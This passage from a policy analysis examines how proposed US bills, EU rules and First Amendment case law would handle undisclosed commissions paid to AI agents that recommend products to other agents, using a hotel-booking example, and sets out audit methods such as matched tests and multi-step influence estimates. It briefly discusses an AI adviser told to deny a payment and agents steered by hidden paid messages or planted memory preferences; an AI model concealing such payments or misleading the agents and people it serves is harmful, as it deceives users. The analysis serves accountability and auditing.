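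The assistant that repeats the adviser's recommendation to its user is harder to classify. Its operator has no deal with the Harbour and may not know that the adviser has one. But the definition of a commercial arrangement doesn't specify who the parties must be, and the Harbour's commission may well influence what the assistant tells the traveller. The adviser's reply could also count as a retrieved source that a third party funded. Read literally, the bill could make the assistant's operator liable for a payment that the adviser had hidden from it, since only the tripled damages depend on what the operator knew. The separate definition of "sponsored content" covers only arrangements between the operator and a third party, which suggests that the drafters had the operator's own deals in mind.

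In the last case, a company's agent favours the company's own products. The disclosure duty probably wouldn't cover this, because no outside seller has given the company anything in exchange for the recommendation. If the adviser and the Harbour were separate companies with the same parent, a court would have to decide whether favours within the group counted as an exchange.

The ban on instructing an AI to deny a commercial relationship suits agents better than the bill's other provisions do, because it applies "when directly asked" and the text doesn't require the question to come from a person. If the bill covered the adviser, the adviser's operator couldn't tell it to answer "no" when the traveller's agent asked about payment.

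### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), or AI AGENT Act, would regulate the buyer's agent instead. Warner published a discussion draft on 29 June and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. It is before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It too will lapse in January if Congress doesn't pass it.

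Under the June draft, people could authorise an agent to act for them on any online platform with more than 50 million American customers. The agent's provider would first have to register with the FTC, which could let it register by attesting to its own compliance. The FTC or an independent certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration, and the FTC would remove providers that broke the rules. *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) describes the result as a registry of trusted agents.

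A registered agent couldn't benefit itself at the user's expense or use the user's data for advertising. It would also have to keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request. Users couldn't waive these duties, and the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine.

The travel adviser wouldn't have to register or disclose anything, because it doesn't act for the traveller on a platform. This would change if the traveller's agent authorised the adviser to make the booking, but not if the agent only asked for advice. The draft allows an agent to pass on its authority only with the user's express permission, and only to someone who accepts the same duties.

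The record-keeping rule has a similar gap. It covers "actions taken on the user's behalf", so the record could show that the agent booked the Harbour but leave out the message that persuaded it to do so.

Davis Wright Tremaine expects that agents acting only in their users' interests might ignore ordinary advertising, which could lead sellers to try to influence the agents instead. The bill could therefore encourage this kind of promotion without requiring anyone to disclose it.

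| Case | AI Advertising Disclosure Act | AI AGENT Act, June draft |
|---|---|---|
| The Harbour's own agent | Mostly outside | Outside; it acts for the hotel |
| The paid travel adviser | Covered if it is large and people use it; doubtful if only agents do | Outside, unless it receives authority to act for the traveller |
| An assistant repeating the advice | Unclear if its operator didn't know about the payment | Must be loyal and careful on large platforms; no explicit duty to report the commission |
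| A company's agent favouring its own products | Probably outside | Prohibited on large platforms if it harms a user who authorised the agent |

### State and European proposals

American states are producing many more bills. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 on chatbots this year. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that a growing number of state laws already require companies to tell consumers that they aren't communicating with a human. These laws don't cover payments, and no state proposal seems to address paid messages that only another agent reads.

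The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act comes closer. Its rule on software that makes contracts for consumers would cover a commission paid to the company behind the traveller's own agent. The adviser could fall outside the rule because it recommends a hotel but doesn't book it.

The Digital Services Act already requires platforms to label advertisements, but the law firm Hogan Lovells explains that it may not apply to AI agents, depending on whether they count as "intermediary services". The European Commission is assessing the question, and Italy's communications and competition authorities disagree about it.

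### Who should carry the duty?

The operator of the promoting agent should have the main duty. It signed the contract with the Harbour and controls what the adviser sends, so it can add a disclosure at almost no cost.

The seller should share responsibility, as it already does under ordinary advertising law. The Harbour could pay commission only to advisers that disclose it. This would be especially useful if the adviser were a small foreign company that regulators couldn't easily reach.

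The operator of the receiving agent can't reliably detect a hidden payment, so holding the operator responsible for one would be unfair. The operator can still have its agent ask whether a payment exists, keep the answer, and tell the user about any payment behind the product it chose. Genasci Smith and colleagues would put duties on both the developer of an agent's underlying model and the company that offers the agent to users. The duty to disclose usually fits the company better, since a model developer won't normally know about a hotel's commission.

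A protocol's designers know even less about individual payments, and an open standard may have no operator that sees the messages. But the designers decide whether a disclosure field is compulsory. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that Anthropic released its Model Context Protocol without built-in authorisation, which controls what an agent may access, and later added it as an option that developers have implemented unevenly. An optional field for disclosing payments would probably be implemented unevenly too.

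The main duty could be quite short:

> If an AI agent recommends a product, and its operator receives a payment or other benefit connected with that product or shares an owner with the seller, the operator must disclose this in the same reply. The disclosure must state who the seller is and on what basis it pays. This duty applies whether the request comes from a person or from software acting for one, and whether or not the connection affected the recommendation. A reply to software must include the disclosure in a form that software can read.

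This wording would cover the adviser, an affiliated hotel and a future payment that depends on a booking. It would not apply to the Harbour's own agent, provided the agent made clear that it belonged to the hotel. It sets no minimum number of users, because filling in a field takes a small operator very little work.

### What American free-speech law allows

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to force people to speak as well as its power to silence them. The leading case on compulsory disclosures in advertising is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require such advertisements to disclose that clients might owe these costs.

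Under *Zauderer*, the government can require an advertiser to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms on which it offers its services. The requirement must be reasonably related to preventing deception, and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. This test is much easier to satisfy than those courts apply to most other compelled speech.

A required disclosure such as "We earn a commission if you book the Harbour" should pass because it is factual, concerns the adviser's own business and takes one line. A compulsory warning that "this advice may be biased" would be riskier because the adviser could reasonably dispute it.

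A disclosure law could fail in court, as one did in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). The Supreme Court blocked a California law requiring unlicensed pregnancy centres to publish a notice, in as many as 13 languages, saying they had no medical licence. The state hadn't shown that confusion about whether the centres were licensed was more than hypothetical, and the notice could drown out the centres' own message. A government that required agents to disclose payments to each other would therefore need evidence that nondisclosure misleads the people the agents serve.

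In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina requirement that professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of the money they had raised went to charity. The Court indicated that a state could still require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals. Charitable appeals get more protection than advertising, so the case doesn't rule out requiring an adviser to state the 15 per cent. But it suggests that a duty to disclose the relationship would be legally safer than a duty to disclose the rate.

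*Zauderer* also applies only to commercial speech. A paid hotel recommendation probably qualifies, but the bill's second trigger covers general advice that may not propose a purchase. A court might give that advice stronger protection, especially if the payment had only a slight effect on it.

Requiring unpaid advisers to declare "none" in a disclosure field raises a similar difficulty. An independent reviewer may not be engaged in commercial speech, and doesn't mislead anyone by saying nothing about payment. Legislators could instead require disclosure only from paid advisers and ban false declarations of "none". A private standards body could still make the field compulsory for everyone who uses its protocol, because the First Amendment restricts the government, not private organisations.

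### Logs, registries and test bookings

The adviser's operator should log each request and reply, along with the instructions and model version in use at the time, so that investigators can check the operator's disclosures. Magaziner's bill requires a registry of arrangements but sets no period for keeping records. Since people could sue up to two years after discovering a violation, logs deleted after 30 days would be of little use. The registry would also need to keep old entries, because otherwise it wouldn't show a commission that ended last month.

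The bill's registry is internal, so neither the traveller nor the Garden could look up the commission. The FTC could demand the registry in an investigation, but a dishonest operator might have left the Harbour out. The Harbour's accounts are a useful check, because a payment of €51 after each booking is harder to hide than a line in a contract.

Investigators could also make test bookings. They would send an ordinary buyer's agent to the adviser, save the adviser's reply, book the hotel it recommended and trace any payment from the hotel to the adviser. If the adviser had received an undisclosed €51, investigators would have evidence of a violation without having to show that the money changed the recommendation.

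### Switching the payment off

If the duty to disclose depended on whether a payment influenced the adviser's recommendation, an investigator would also have to estimate what the adviser would have recommended without the payment. Qiu and Mei call this influence estimation and make it one of their three practical requirements for trustworthy commercial influence, along with being able to identify the influence and to contest it.

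In a matched test, the operator or an auditor sends the same requests to two copies of the adviser. The copies have the same model, hotel data and instructions, except that only one has the commission arrangement. Both start each request with an empty memory, so earlier conversations can't affect the result.

Suppose each copy answers 1,000 independent requests. The adviser recommends the Harbour 620 times with the commission and 410 times without it, or 62 per cent against 41 per cent. The difference is 21 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures the uncertainty due to chance, is

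√(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000 + 0.41 × 0.59 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, from about 17 to 25 points. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The interval is correct only if the results are independent. If the auditor used only 100 different requests and repeated each one ten times, the answers to each request might be nearly identical. In the worst case, each copy would provide only 100 independent results, and the interval would widen to about 7 to 35 points.

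Even a clear result wouldn't show that the payment changed a particular traveller's recommendation. The test implies that at least 21 of every 62 recommendations, or about a third, depended on the commission. American civil courts usually require proof that a claim is more likely true than not, so this figure alone might not be enough for one traveller to prove a loss. It would be much stronger evidence for a regulator assessing the adviser's overall conduct.

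The operator can quite easily switch off a commission that is written into the model's instructions. If it trained the model on material that the Harbour had funded, there may be no unpaid version of the model to compare it with. Qiu and Mei also point out that commercial influence can enter when a system retrieves documents, before the model writes anything. An auditor would then need the retrieval index or ranking scores, which outsiders usually can't get.

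A hotel could run a rougher test from outside by changing its own payments. The Garden could join the adviser's commission scheme in randomly chosen weeks and stay out in the others, while sending the same requests throughout. If the adviser recommended the Garden much more often in the weeks when it was in the scheme, payment would be the most likely cause.

### Influence on later steps

A matched test is harder to run when the payment affects an early step and the purchase comes later. Suppose the adviser sends the traveller's agent to a booking tool that favours partner hotels. Qiu and Mei describe the final choice in this kind of chain as

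P(x | u, c) = Σₜ Σ_Xₜ P(x | Xₜ, u, c) · P(Xₜ | c, t) · P(t | c, Tools, s)

As before, x is the product, u the user's preferences and c the situation. The tool is t, Xₜ is the set of options it returns and s is the commercial signal that affects the choice of tool. For each route to the product, the formula multiplies the chances of reaching the tool, getting certain options from it and choosing the product from among them. It then adds up the results for all routes.

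For example, say the traveller's agent books the Harbour 70 per cent of the time with the partner tool and 30 per cent with a general one. A payment raises the chance that the adviser sends it to the partner tool from 40 to 80 per cent. The Harbour's overall share of bookings then rises from 46 to 62 per cent:

- without the payment: 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46
- with the payment: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

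An auditor who tested only the last step would find no influence, because the payment doesn't change how the agent chooses once it has reached a given tool. To find the 16-point effect, the auditor would have to run the whole chain with and without the payment. Different companies may operate the adviser, the booking tool and the traveller's agent, so the auditor could need access to all three.

Choosing a tool can also remove competitors completely. Qiu and Mei contrast this with a biased search page, where a person can still scroll down to a rival. If the partner tool doesn't list the Garden, the traveller's agent has no record of rejecting it, and its logs will show a reasonable choice from the hotels listed.

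Influence on an agent's memory is even harder to test. If the adviser leads the traveller's agent to store a preference for waterfront hotels, the effect could appear months later in a booking the adviser had no part in. By then the agent will have learned other things from the traveller, so investigators would need to follow many similar agents over time to separate the causes. The effect on each booking may also be small. If the Harbour's share were near 50 per cent and differed by only two points between the groups, each group would need about 4,800 independent bookings before the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.
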